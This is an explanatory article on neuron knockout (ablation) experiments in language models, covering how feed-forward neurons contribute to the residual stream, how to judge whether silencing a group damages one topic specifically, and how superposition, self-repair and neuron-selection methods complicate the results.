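# Whether disabling a group of neurons in a language model damages one topic more than others

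## What a neuron knockout is and when it counts as topic-specific

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next word is. It contains hundreds of thousands of small computing units called neurons, some of which become much more active on certain subjects than on others. To test whether the model depends on those neurons for a subject, researchers switch them off. For example, they set the neurons that seem tied to chemistry to zero while the model runs, then check whether it gets worse only at chemistry. This is called a neuron knockout, or an ablation in many papers.

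The results so far disagree. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) knocked out neurons chosen for one task. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average on other tasks of the same kind (from one grammar task to another, for instance), but by only 2.5% on tasks of a different kind. In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) found a similarly clear separation between English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, but not between academic subjects.

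### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually single tokens, and rare words are split into several. In the example vocabulary from Columbia University's language processing course, *COMS 4705*, "undoubtedly" is one token, while "bestest" is split.

The model uses the tokens so far to compute a score for every entry in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example in *Speech and Language Processing* with the vocabulary cut down to four words. After "So long and thanks for", "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Training on enormous amounts of text adjusts the network's weights so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. Most of what a model can do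 in chemistry or law comes from this training.

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. At each token's position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as a representation of that token. Each layer adds to these numbers twice. First an attention block brings in information from earlier positions, and then a feed-forward block (also called an MLP), which works on one position at a time, adds its own contribution. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes the result as the sum of the starting list and everything the blocks have added. The model computes the scores for the next token from that sum.

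### Where a neuron sits

The neurons in these experiments are inside the feed-forward blocks. Each one does a small calculation:

1. It multiplies the numbers in the residual stream by its input weights and adds up the products.
2. A nonlinear function reshapes the total. The simplest one, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The result is the neuron's activation.
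3. The activation multiplies the neuron's output weights, a second list as long as the stream itself, and the block adds the product to the stream.

Take a stream of only two numbers, 1 and 2, and a neuron with input weights 0.5 and 1. The total is 2.5, and ReLU leaves it there. If the output weights are 0.2 and −0.4, the neuron adds 0.5 to the first number and takes 1 away from the second. Real streams have thousands of numbers, and every block has thousands of neurons that do this side by side. With *n* for a neuron's activation and *w* for its output weights, a block of *m* neurons adds

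n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₘwₘ

to the stream. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) likened this to a memory. The input weights act as a key that matches some pattern in the text, and the output weights are the value that the block retrieves when the pattern turns up. If the comparison holds, it makes sense to ask what a given neuron is about. Ferrando and colleagues add a mathematical reason for looking in this spot: the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes single neurons likelier to mean something on their own than coordinates that one could rotate into each other without changing the output.

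Newer models often have a gated design, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights and so computes two weighted sums. The neuron applies the nonlinearity to one sum and multiplies the result by the other. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), which studies models of this type, treats this product as the neuron's activation because it is the last value before the output weights. It also notes that "neuron" can mean a single dimension of any activation in a network. In work on topic knockouts, the word usually means a feed-forward unit, measured after the nonlinearity and before the output weights. Armstrong and colleagues count 229,376 of these units in Llama-3.2-3B and 458,752 in Mistral-7B, both small models by current standards.

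### What a knockout changes

A forward pass is one run of the model from input tokens to next-token probabilities. A knockout replaces the activations of the chosen neurons during that pass, usually with zero but sometimes with an average value or a value from another text. In the two-number example, setting the neuron to zero would make it add nothing, so the stream would stay at 1 and 2. The knockout does not change the weights, so removing it restores the original model.

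Researchers normally silence a whole group of neurons, chosen because they all seem tied to the same content. Some authors call such a group a cluster, a community or a shell. Armstrong and colleagues zero the group in all layers at once and at every token position.

Silencing a group of neurons removes their terms from the sums that their layers add to the residual stream. Later layers then compute from an altered stream, so the activations of other neurons change too, and attention blocks carry the change forward to later tokens. A researcher who measures the model's output sees the combined effect of all these changes. If a neuron's activation is already zero on some text, silencing it makes no difference to the output on that text. Neurons that are active only on chemistry are therefore appealing targets, because silencing them should in principle leave other topics unaffected.

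Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare targeted ablation with the study of brain lesions, where a lost ability is a clue to what the injured region did. They also note that older experiments found networks tend to get worse gradually when units are disabled at random. Any large enough knockout will therefore do some harm, whatever its neurons did, and researchers have to account for that.

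### How to read the damage

One measure is negative log-likelihood (NLL), the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token, averaged over a text. Its unit is the nat, and higher is worse. If the model gives a probability of 0.44 to "all", the true next token after "So long and thanks for", the NLL of that token is 0.82. If a knockout halves the probability to 0.22, the NLL rises to 1.51. Halving the probability always adds 0.69. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average NLL.

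The other common measure is accuracy on questions. MMLU, a standard test, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 areas, including medicine, mathematics and law. The researcher counts the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

The two measures can give different results for the same knockout. If the probability of the correct letter drops from 0.9 to 0.4 but is still the highest of the four, NLL rises and accuracy does not change. But NLL on running text can understate the damage, because a chemistry article is mostly ordinary English, and a model that had lost its knowledge of chemistry would still predict most of the tokens well.

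### The test for a topic-specific knockout

Suppose researchers have found one neuron group each for chemistry, law and music. They silence one group at a time and measure how much the NLL rises on texts about each topic. For the chemistry group, the rise on chemistry texts is the target damage, and the rise on law and music texts is the off-target damage. They also silence equally many neurons drawn at random, which is the random control. The numbers below are invented, in nats:

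| Silenced neurons | Chemistry texts | Law texts | Music texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry group | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Law group | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Music group | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Random control | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The chemistry knockout is topic-specific because its target damage clearly exceeds both its off-target damage and the damage from the random control. Silencing the law group does far more damage than silencing random neurons, but the damage is general, with law affected hardly more than music. The group may well serve something that all the texts share, such as grammar. Silencing the music group has no effect beyond chance, even if its neurons are very active on texts about music. If the random control had been 0.60 in every column, the law result would show only that silencing that many neurons damages the model.

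A damage matrix is a table with one row per silenced group and one column per tested topic. If all the groups are topic-specific, the large values lie on the diagonal.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) contains a small-scale example, using the two senses of 53 ambiguous words in GPT-2. Silencing neurons that favoured one sense raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with that sense and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Silencing a control group of the same size, with no preference for either sense, changed perplexity by −0.07 and +0.17 respectively.

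A stricter design also runs the test in reverse. *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (2026) looks at "archetypes", patterns such as the tipping point that recur in many fields. A model first named both the archetype and the topic of a text correctly. When the archetype's neurons were silenced, it named a wrong archetype but still got the topic right. When the topic's neurons were silenced instead, it no longer named the topic correctly but could still name the archetype. This reversal can't be explained by one question being easier to disrupt than the other. The random control had at least as many neurons in every layer as the archetype's group, which matters because a knockout may do more harm in one layer than in another.

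There is no agreed threshold for how much larger the target damage must be, and papers have drawn different conclusions from ratios of about two. For academic subjects, Armstrong and colleagues found target damage of up to 2.4 times the off-target damage and concluded that subjects have no dedicated neurons. For languages and code, the ratio was 37 or more. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) silenced neurons chosen for Vietnamese in LLaMA2-7B. Subtracting the random control from their accuracy figures gives a ratio of about 1.9, and they call the neurons language-selective but not exclusive.

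### Three claims that people run together

"The model has chemistry neurons" can mean that certain neurons fire more on chemistry, that the model needs them for chemistry, or that it needs them for chemistry and nothing else. Each claim is stronger than the one before, and each requires different evidence.

Recording activations can show that a neuron responds to a topic, but not that the model needs the neuron for that topic. Le and Li show this with LAPE, an earlier method that selects neurons by how often they fire on a language. Silencing the LAPE neurons for English took accuracy on an English test from 45.79% to 45.76%, while silencing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 3.3 percentage points. The neurons selected for English were, if anything, less necessary than random ones. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes a similar, earlier finding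 in image networks, where some units that responded strongly to one class of image were critical for recognising that class, but many were unimportant. However, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) also lists work in which removing units selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones. Activation alone can't settle whether a neuron is needed, because the neuron's effect also depends on its output weights and on whether later layers use its output.

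It is also not enough that the neurons carry information about the topic. Armstrong and colleagues could identify the academic subject of a question from the model's activations more than 85% of the time, but subject knockouts in the same models did not separate the subjects. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) distinguish information that a network encodes from information that it uses, and they found that the two overlap but are not the same. Millière and Buckner compare this to block letters thrown into a pond. Good enough instruments could recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond does not use it.

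To support the second claim, a researcher has to silence the neurons and find more damage to the target than in the random control. The third claim also requires checking the off-target columns. When Le and Li silenced the English neurons that their method had found, the English score fell by 11.0 points, but that drop alone doesn't show that the damage was specific to English. The Vietnamese score also fell by 9.1 points, from 37.2%, losing a larger share of its margin over guessing than the English score did. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of the parts of a model that carry out particular tasks, scores necessity and specificity separately.

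Even if a knockout damages only one of the tested topics, it may also damage topics that nobody tested. For example, a chemistry knockout that spares law and music might still ruin biology. A group of neurons can also be topic-specific when its individual neurons are not. *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* found specific groups even though the vast majority of neurons contributed to several archetypes or topics. This would be expected if models use superposition, which means storing more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap.

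Which claim matters depends on the researcher's goal. The second claim helps researchers understand how a model arrives at its answers, even if the damage is general. Removing unwanted content requires the third. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) proposed reducing a model's bias by finding the neurons responsible for attributes such as gender and race, but silencing those neurons would also impair any other functions they serve. Researchers also label neurons after looking at the texts on which they fire. Such a label rests on the first claim alone, and a knockout can show whether the model depends on the neuron for anything the label describes.

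## Why damage can spread to other topics or fail to appear

Topics share neurons in real models, so a knockout aimed at one topic also harms others. Models also have parts that compensate for a loss, so silencing neurons that serve a topic may do little harm. If every topic had its own neurons and the model had no other way of handling the topic, every damage matrix would have large values on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere.

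### How two topics can share neurons and stay separate

Millière and Buckner contrast two views of how a network represents a concept. In the localised view, a single neuron or a small group represents it. The usual example is the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that fires only when a person thinks of their grandmother. In the distributed view, which has largely replaced the localised one, a concept is a pattern of activity over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic.

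A pattern of this kind can be treated as a direction, meaning a fixed set of weights over the neurons. In a layer of two neurons, for example, texts about topic A might produce the activations (0.8, 0.6), and texts about topic B might produce (−0.6, 0.8). (Gated neurons can have negative activations.) To measure how much of topic A is present, a later layer can multiply the two activations by 0.8 and 0.6 and add the products. An A text gives 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and a B text gives −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. Using the weights −0.6 and 0.8 instead gives 1 for a B text and 0 for an A text. These weighted sums separate the two topics perfectly because the two directions are at right angles.

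Now set neuron 1 to zero. The A text becomes (0, 0.6). Its squared length was 1 and is now 0.36, so the knockout has removed 64% of it. The B text becomes (0, 0.8) and loses 36%. The full results are:

| Silenced neurons | Removed from topic A | Removed from topic B |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 64% | 36% |
| Neuron 2 | 36% | 64% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

No choice of neurons removes A and spares B, although subtracting the direction (0.8, 0.6) itself would do exactly that. The same rule holds for a layer of any size. If a topic's direction has weights w₁, w₂, … wₘ whose squares add up to 1, then

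share of the topic removed = sum of wᵢ² over the silenced neurons.

If all of a topic's weight is on one neuron, silencing that neuron removes the whole topic, but if the weight is spread evenly over 10,000 neurons, silencing 100 of them removes only 1% of it.

Measuring damage by accuracy can hide the fact that two topics share a neuron. With neuron 1 silenced, the A text gives a reading of 0.36 for A and 0.48 for B, so a model that picks the topic with the larger reading would label it B. The B text still gives 0.64 for B against 0.48 for A. Accuracy would drop from 100% to zero on A and stay at 100% on B, so the damage would seem limited to A even though the B text's reading for B fell by more than a third.

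### Why models let features overlap

The two-neuron layer holds two topics, one per neuron. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks learn to do this when the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

The networks had to compress a list of features into fewer hidden dimensions and then reconstruct the list. One network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones in one dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

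Two costs compete here. For a purely linear network, Elhage and colleagues give the training loss in roughly this form:

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

*Wᵢ* is the direction of feature *i* and *Iᵢ* is its importance. The first sum is the loss from leaving features out, which is zero when every direction has length 1. The second sum is the loss from interference between pairs of different features, which is zero when all directions are at right angles. Two dimensions can hold only two such directions, and in a linear network, adding a third never lowers the total loss.

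A ReLU on the output can remove the false readings that overlapping features cause in one another. When five directions of length 1 form a pentagon, a feature that is present on its own causes a false reading of 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and −0.81 on each of the other two. The ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, and a small negative constant added beforehand can cancel the 0.31. Serious errors arise only when several features are present together and their false readings add up. Two unrelated features that each occur in 10% of inputs coincide in 1% of inputs, but two that each occur in 1% coincide in only one input out of 10,000. Overlap between rare features therefore seldom causes serious errors, and most of what a language model has learned about is absent from most text.

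Large layers can also fit far more directions per dimension than the pentagon does, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

A knockout in a layer like this can't fully remove some features and leave all the others intact. Suppose one corner of the pentagon lies exactly along neuron 1. By the sum-of-squares rule, silencing neuron 1 removes all of that feature, but also 65% of each of two others and 10% of each of the remaining two.

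Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. There is some evidence that feed-forward neurons in large models are less entangled than one might expect. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons behind subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as the choice of "are" over "is" after "The parents". With all other neurons held at their average activation, about 200 neurons reproduced almost the whole preference for the correct verb, counting a neuron once for each word position where it mattered. Silencing these neurons removed almost all of the preference. So a behaviour can depend on very few neurons, though the experiment did not test whether those neurons also serve other purposes.

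### What sharing does to a damage matrix

It's tempting to assume that a distributed topic can't produce a topic-specific knockout, but a short calculation shows otherwise. Suppose every neuron in a large layer has some weight in every topic, with all the weights drawn independently from the same bell curve. No neuron belongs to chemistry in any sense. A researcher now silences the neurons whose chemistry weights are largest, whether positive or negative:

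| Share of neurons silenced | Removed from chemistry | Removed from law |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 1% |
| 10% | 44% | 10% |
| 50% | 93% | 50% |

Silencing random neurons would remove the same share of chemistry as the law column shows. The chemistry knockout therefore beats both the off-target damage and the random control, purely because the researcher picked the neurons that happened to matter most for chemistry. A diagonal damage matrix is thus compatible with a thoroughly distributed representation. The ratio of target to off-target removal also shrinks from about 8 to less than 2 as the group grows, so ratios from groups of very different sizes are hard to compare. (Performance does not fall in strict proportion to the share removed, so these figures are no guide to the exact ratios in a real experiment.)

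Real topics share more neurons than they would if each topic's neurons were drawn independently. Every question on a test like MMLU requires the model to handle grammar and pick a letter, so disabling neurons that serve these shared skills damages all topics together.

Whether the damage stays within one topic also depends on the size of the silenced parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared two sizes across six tasks and five models. When the researchers silenced whole feed-forward blocks and attention heads (the units that work in parallel inside an attention block), silencing a task's own set lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than silencing the other tasks' sets. A different selection method raised the gap to 5.4 points. The sets for different tasks consisted largely of the same feed-forward blocks. When the researchers selected individual neurons in the same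 models, silencing each task's own set damaged it far more than silencing the other tasks' sets.

Damage that spreads to other topics is therefore poor evidence that a model stores those topics as one. In the two-neuron layer, silencing both neurons destroys A and B, even though a readout could tell them apart without error beforehand. This may partly explain why Armstrong and colleagues could decode academic subjects but not separate them by knockout. Another possible explanation is that the model does not use the decoded information.

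Millière and Buckner argue more generally that disabling some neurons in a distributed system affects more than the functions tied to those neurons, because it disrupts interactions across the whole network. This makes the effect of local damage on overall behaviour hard to interpret. They see more promise in interventions that edit a distributed pattern directly. One such method trains a simple classifier to detect a concept in the activations, removes the information the classifier relied on, and repeats the process with new classifiers to remove more of the concept.

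This is a good reason for caution, but how strong a reason depends on how widely a topic's weight is spread, which varies. Armstrong and colleagues found ratios of 37 or more for languages and code, which would be surprising if the weight were spread evenly.

### Backups and the Hydra effect

Sharing explains why the wrong columns of a damage matrix can be large. Redundancy can make the right one small.

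*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) illustrates redundancy with a component C that becomes active if either A or B is active. When both are active, disabling just one changes nothing because the other still activates C. A researcher who tests them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. In real models, redundancy is often partial. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), one neuron in a group of six could perform most of the group's function alone. In research on single facts, neuron sets that can substitute for one another are called degenerate knowledge neurons.

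McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured how a model reacts to the loss of a whole attention or feed-forward block. They gave a 32-layer model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 factual prompts, such as the opening of a sentence about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one block with its output on other prompts, and compared two quantities:

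- **Direct effect:** how much the block's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next token.
- **Total effect:** how much that score changes when they replace the block's output and let all later layers respond.

The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers, which is unexpected because later layers lose an input they may need. After an attention block was disabled, a later one often contributed more. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the preferred token's score, lowered it less after the loss.

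In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. They were also quite regular, and at layer 23 the direct effect of an attention block accounted for 92% of the variation in the compensation. The model had these backups even though it was trained without dropout, the technique of randomly switching off parts of a network during training that earlier researchers had suspected of causing them. McGrath and colleagues conjecture instead that training itself sometimes breaks components and so favors networks that can compensate.

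*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied single attention heads on ordinary text. The main experiment used a million tokens from the training data of the model Pythia-1B. The paper defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's score when a head's output is replaced, minus the change in the head's direct effect on that score. If the replacement removes a direct contribution of 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

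Many heads in later layers showed self-repair in models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the model overcompensated and did better without the head.

Some of the repair came from rescaling rather than from any backup. Before computing its scores, a model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the division amplifies whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. In one head they examined closely, the amplification occurred on every token when they set the head's output to zero, and on 91% of tokens when they replaced it with the head's output from other text. Neuron knockouts usually set outputs to zero too, so some of the resilience they show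 may be a by-product of the method.

### Compensation among feed-forward neurons

Most of this evidence comes from disabling attention, whereas topic knockouts silence feed-forward neurons. In Rushing and Nanda's experiments, feed-forward neurons helped compensate for disabled attention heads. When the researchers disabled one head in Llama-7B, the top neuron of the 11,008 in the last feed-forward block made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens where the head mattered most. The neurons that compensated varied with the prompt. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

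Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, intervened directly on feed-forward neurons in four models with seven to nine billion parameters. The task was to classify statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the difference in score between the right and the wrong answer.

The researchers then varied the true-or-false signal in these core neurons step by step. They wrote the dose as λ, with 1 for the intact model, 0 for no signal and −1 for the signal of the opposite answer. At each step they measured how much 81 later components, including other neurons, contributed to the right answer. For 68 of them the contribution followed a straight line:

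contribution = baseline + slope × λ

The slope was negative for 52 of the 68 components, meaning that they supported the right answer more when the core signal was weaker. Ahmad and colleagues call these components counterweights because they oppose the core neurons even when the model is intact. On this account, a knockout removes the signal that the counterweights were opposing rather than activating a dormant backup.

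Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have one clear explanation, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does. The straight lines are good evidence for Ahmad and colleagues' view on this task, where rescaling the stream explained at most 4.5% of the response. But they tested only one task, at one answer position. They also chose the 81 components for having output weights that favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may not be as high among neurons in general.

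Opposition between layers seems to be common. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of the seven model families they examined, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added. Feed-forward blocks did most of the undoing. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer could supply some of it instead, most strongly in early layers. They caution that this replacement may have a separate cause, since removing a contribution puts the model into states that never occur in normal use.

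The 70% recovery in the Chinchilla model may not apply to a group of chemistry neurons, but there is no reason to expect zero compensation.

### What redundancy does to a damage matrix

Suppose a model has two separate sets of chemistry neurons, P and Q, and either set is enough for it to answer chemistry questions. Silencing only P or only Q does no more harm than the random control, so a damage matrix with one row for each set would suggest that the model has no chemistry neurons. Silencing both sets together would ruin its performance on chemistry but not on law or music.

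*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes attention heads in GPT-2 small that compensate when others are removed. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three heads help supply the name. Removing all three changes the score difference between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

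Backups are also hard to find in advance. Gong and colleagues prove that, in an intact model, a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component. Both can have the same activation, and the output can stay the same when either one is slightly changed or silenced on its own. Researchers mostly use such measurements to select topic neurons, so they may silence the neurons that normally process the topic and miss those that can replace them.

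Gong and colleagues propose measuring the effect of silencing each candidate backup twice, once in the intact model and once with the main components already removed, and looking for candidates whose effect is larger after the removal. They scored how well each method ranked the eight known backups above other attention heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their method scored 0.941, and the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. They tested this on attention heads, but the same comparison is possible for neurons.

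Another approach is to start from a disrupted run and restore one component at a time. In the example where either A or B is enough, restoring either one alone brings C back. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that disrupting components can't identify every member of such an either-or arrangement, while restoring them can. But restoring misses components that only work together, which disrupting can find.

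A null result therefore does not prove that a topic has no neurons. In the chemistry example, P might do all the chemistry processing in the intact model, yet disabling it might still show no damage to chemistry. The result counts against the claim that the model needs P. This evidence is stronger when the group is large and the measure is sensitive, because compensation is usually incomplete and some damage should show. It is much weaker when the group is small and accuracy is the only measure.

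Redundancy can also make a shared group of neurons look topic-specific. If a group contributes equally to chemistry and law, but other neurons can take over its role in law, disabling the group will damage only chemistry. In the matrix, the group would then appear to serve chemistry alone.

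## How neurons are assigned to a topic

Researchers usually assign neurons to a topic, such as chemistry, by scoring every neuron in the model and keeping those with the best scores. Activation-based methods score a neuron by how strongly or how often it fires on the topic, and attribution-based methods by how much it seems to contribute to the model's output. A few methods sort neurons into groups first and label the groups by topic afterwards. Different methods can select very different neurons for the same topic, so if disabling a group doesn't damage its topic more than others, the selection method may be the reason.

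### Selecting by activation

The simplest methods compare two collections of text. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, wanted to remove a model's ability to handle computer code while keeping its other abilities. They ran the model on code and on general text and gave each neuron the score

importance on code ÷ (importance on general text + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They tried four measures of importance: how often the activation is above zero, its mean absolute value, its root mean square and its standard deviation. All four assume that zero is a neuron's resting value and that departures from it carry information. The choice hardly mattered in one model and mattered a good deal in another. The mean absolute value was the most reliable overall.

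Pochinkov and Schoots then removed the top-scoring 2% of neurons, recomputed the scores in the altered model, and repeated the process. Recomputing can identify neurons that take over the function of those already removed, and this approach worked slightly better than removing many neurons at once.

With several topics, researchers can compare them all at once. Armstrong and colleagues use the domain share:

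share = mean absolute activation on the topic ÷ sum of the mean absolute activations on all topics

With four topics, a neuron that is equally active on all of them has a share of 0.25 for each. The neurons below are invented:

| Neuron | Chemistry | Law | Music | History | Chemistry share | Chemistry ÷ average of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 2.5 |
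| B | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 27 |
| C | 0.009 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 | 0.90 | 27 |
| D | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0.27 | 1.1 |

Neurons A and B both have an activation of 0.9 on chemistry, but A's activations add up to 2.0 and B's to 1.0. Chemistry's share is therefore 0.9 ÷ 2.0 = 0.45 for A and 0.9 ÷ 1.0 = 0.90 for B.

The last column is Pochinkov and Schoots's ratio, with the other three topics in equal parts as the general text and ε left out. It puts the neurons in the same order as the share does. This is always so, because with *K* topics

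share = ratio ÷ (ratio + *K* − 1)

The two methods are therefore more similar than they appear, and they share the same limitations. Neuron C's activation is a hundred times weaker than B's on every topic, but C gets the same score unless ε is large enough to lower its ratio. Neuron D ranks last even though its activation rises by 1 on chemistry, which is more than B's entire activation. Neither formula includes the output weights, so neither can show how much a neuron changes the residual stream.

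LAPE, which stands for language activation probability entropy, counts how often a neuron fires and ignores how strongly. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, compute it as follows:

1. Run the model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language, and record how often each neuron's activation is above zero in each language.
2. Divide a neuron's firing rates by their sum, so that the results p₁, p₂, … add up to 1.
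3. Compute the entropy, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, which is low when the firing is concentrated in few languages.
4. Keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

With four languages, a neuron that fires only on Chinese has an entropy of 0. One that fires equally often on Chinese and Japanese and never on the others has an entropy of 0.69, and one that fires equally often on all four has 1.39. A neuron that fires on one Chinese token in a million and on nothing else would also have an entropy of 0, so Tang and colleagues require a minimum firing rate in at least one language, set at the 95th percentile of all firing rates. In the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, a neuron had to fire on more than 51.5% of tokens in at least one language.

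*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron shared by several languages still counts as "language-specific" for each of them if its entropy is low enough. Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 language-specific neurons in the large LLaMA-2 model, but their counts for the seven languages add up to about 34,500, an average of 1.5 languages per neuron. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same, probably because the two languages share characters.

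English received only 836 neurons, while every other language received about 5,000 or more. Tang and colleagues speculate that the model's dominant language needs fewer dedicated neurons. The neurons that serve English may also serve other languages, which would raise their entropy and keep them off the list. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies LAPE to programming languages, warns that the results depend heavily on the thresholds.

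### A fixed budget always returns a group

Armstrong and colleagues rank neurons by their share for a topic and select the top 2%, which is 9,175 neurons in Mistral-7B. If every chemistry share lay between 0.24 and 0.26, this rule would still select 9,175 "chemistry neurons", even though none of them would be really specialized for chemistry.

The academic subjects came fairly close to this. No neuron in the three models had a share above 0.60 for any subject, and 99% of neurons had no share above 0.388. At least half of the neurons in each subject group must therefore have had shares of 0.388 or less. A neuron with a share of 0.388 is less than twice as active on its own subject as it is, on average, on the other three.

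For languages and code, between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons had a share above 0.60. But the four groups together contained almost 8% of all neurons, so most of their members also fell below 0.60. Knockouts of these groups were still very specific, perhaps because the few strongly selective members accounted for most of the effect. A low average share is therefore a reason to doubt that a knockout will be specific, but it does not rule that out.

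Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, applied the ratio method to a version of Mistral 7B with random weights, which had learned nothing at all. The method still returned a group for each type of text. The groups even overlapped in patterns similar to those in the trained model. Pochinkov and colleagues take this as evidence for a weak form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that some useful structure is already present in a network before training. A simpler explanation is that similar texts contain similar words, and even random weights respond similarly to similar input. (Their printed formula has the ratio upside down, which would select the neurons least active on the topic, but they describe the method as analogous to the earlier one.)

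One remedy is an absolute threshold. If a neuron must have a share above 0.60 to be assigned to a topic, no neurons are assigned to the academic subjects, which is itself informative. In the trained model, Pochinkov and colleagues instead kept adding neurons to a group until disabling it cut next-token accuracy on its topic by 20%. Every group therefore did the same damage to its own topic, which made damage to other topics easier to compare across groups. But the groups varied widely in size, averaging 3.4% of all neurons with a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points, so each needs a random control group of the same size.

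### Selecting by contribution

Attribution-based methods try to predict what a knockout would do without performing it. The basic score, used in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, is the absolute value of

activation × gradient

A neuron's score is its activation multiplied by its gradient, which is the rate at which the log probability of the model's preferred next token changes as the activation changes. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.02, which is roughly how much the log probability would change if the activation were set to zero. A neuron with an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.4 scores 0.20, ten times as much, even though it is only a quarter as active. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the scores of all neurons, whereas silencing hundreds of thousands of neurons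 individually would take a run for each.

The same study compared eight scores. For each one, the researchers grouped neurons that scored highly together, then counted the test prompts on which some group was both necessary and sufficient for at least one layer's contribution to the prediction. The success rate was 9.94% for activation times gradient and 6.31% for the gradient alone. It was 2.5% to 2.7% for the three scores based only on activations, slightly below the 2.91% for groups made by shuffling neurons among the successful groups. The shuffled groups had an advantage because their neurons had already been selected using the gradient-based score. These results are good evidence for using gradients to explain single predictions, but they bear less directly on topics, for which researchers average activations over many texts.

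A gradient describes the effect of a very small change in a neuron's activation, but silencing the neuron is a large change. Suppose an output equals the activation up to 1 and stays at 1 above that, and the activation is 2. The gradient there is zero, so a score that multiplies the activation by the gradient is also zero, even though silencing the neuron would take the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along the path from zero to the actual activation. Here the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which matches the effect of silencing the neuron. The method needs a separate backward pass for every step along the path.

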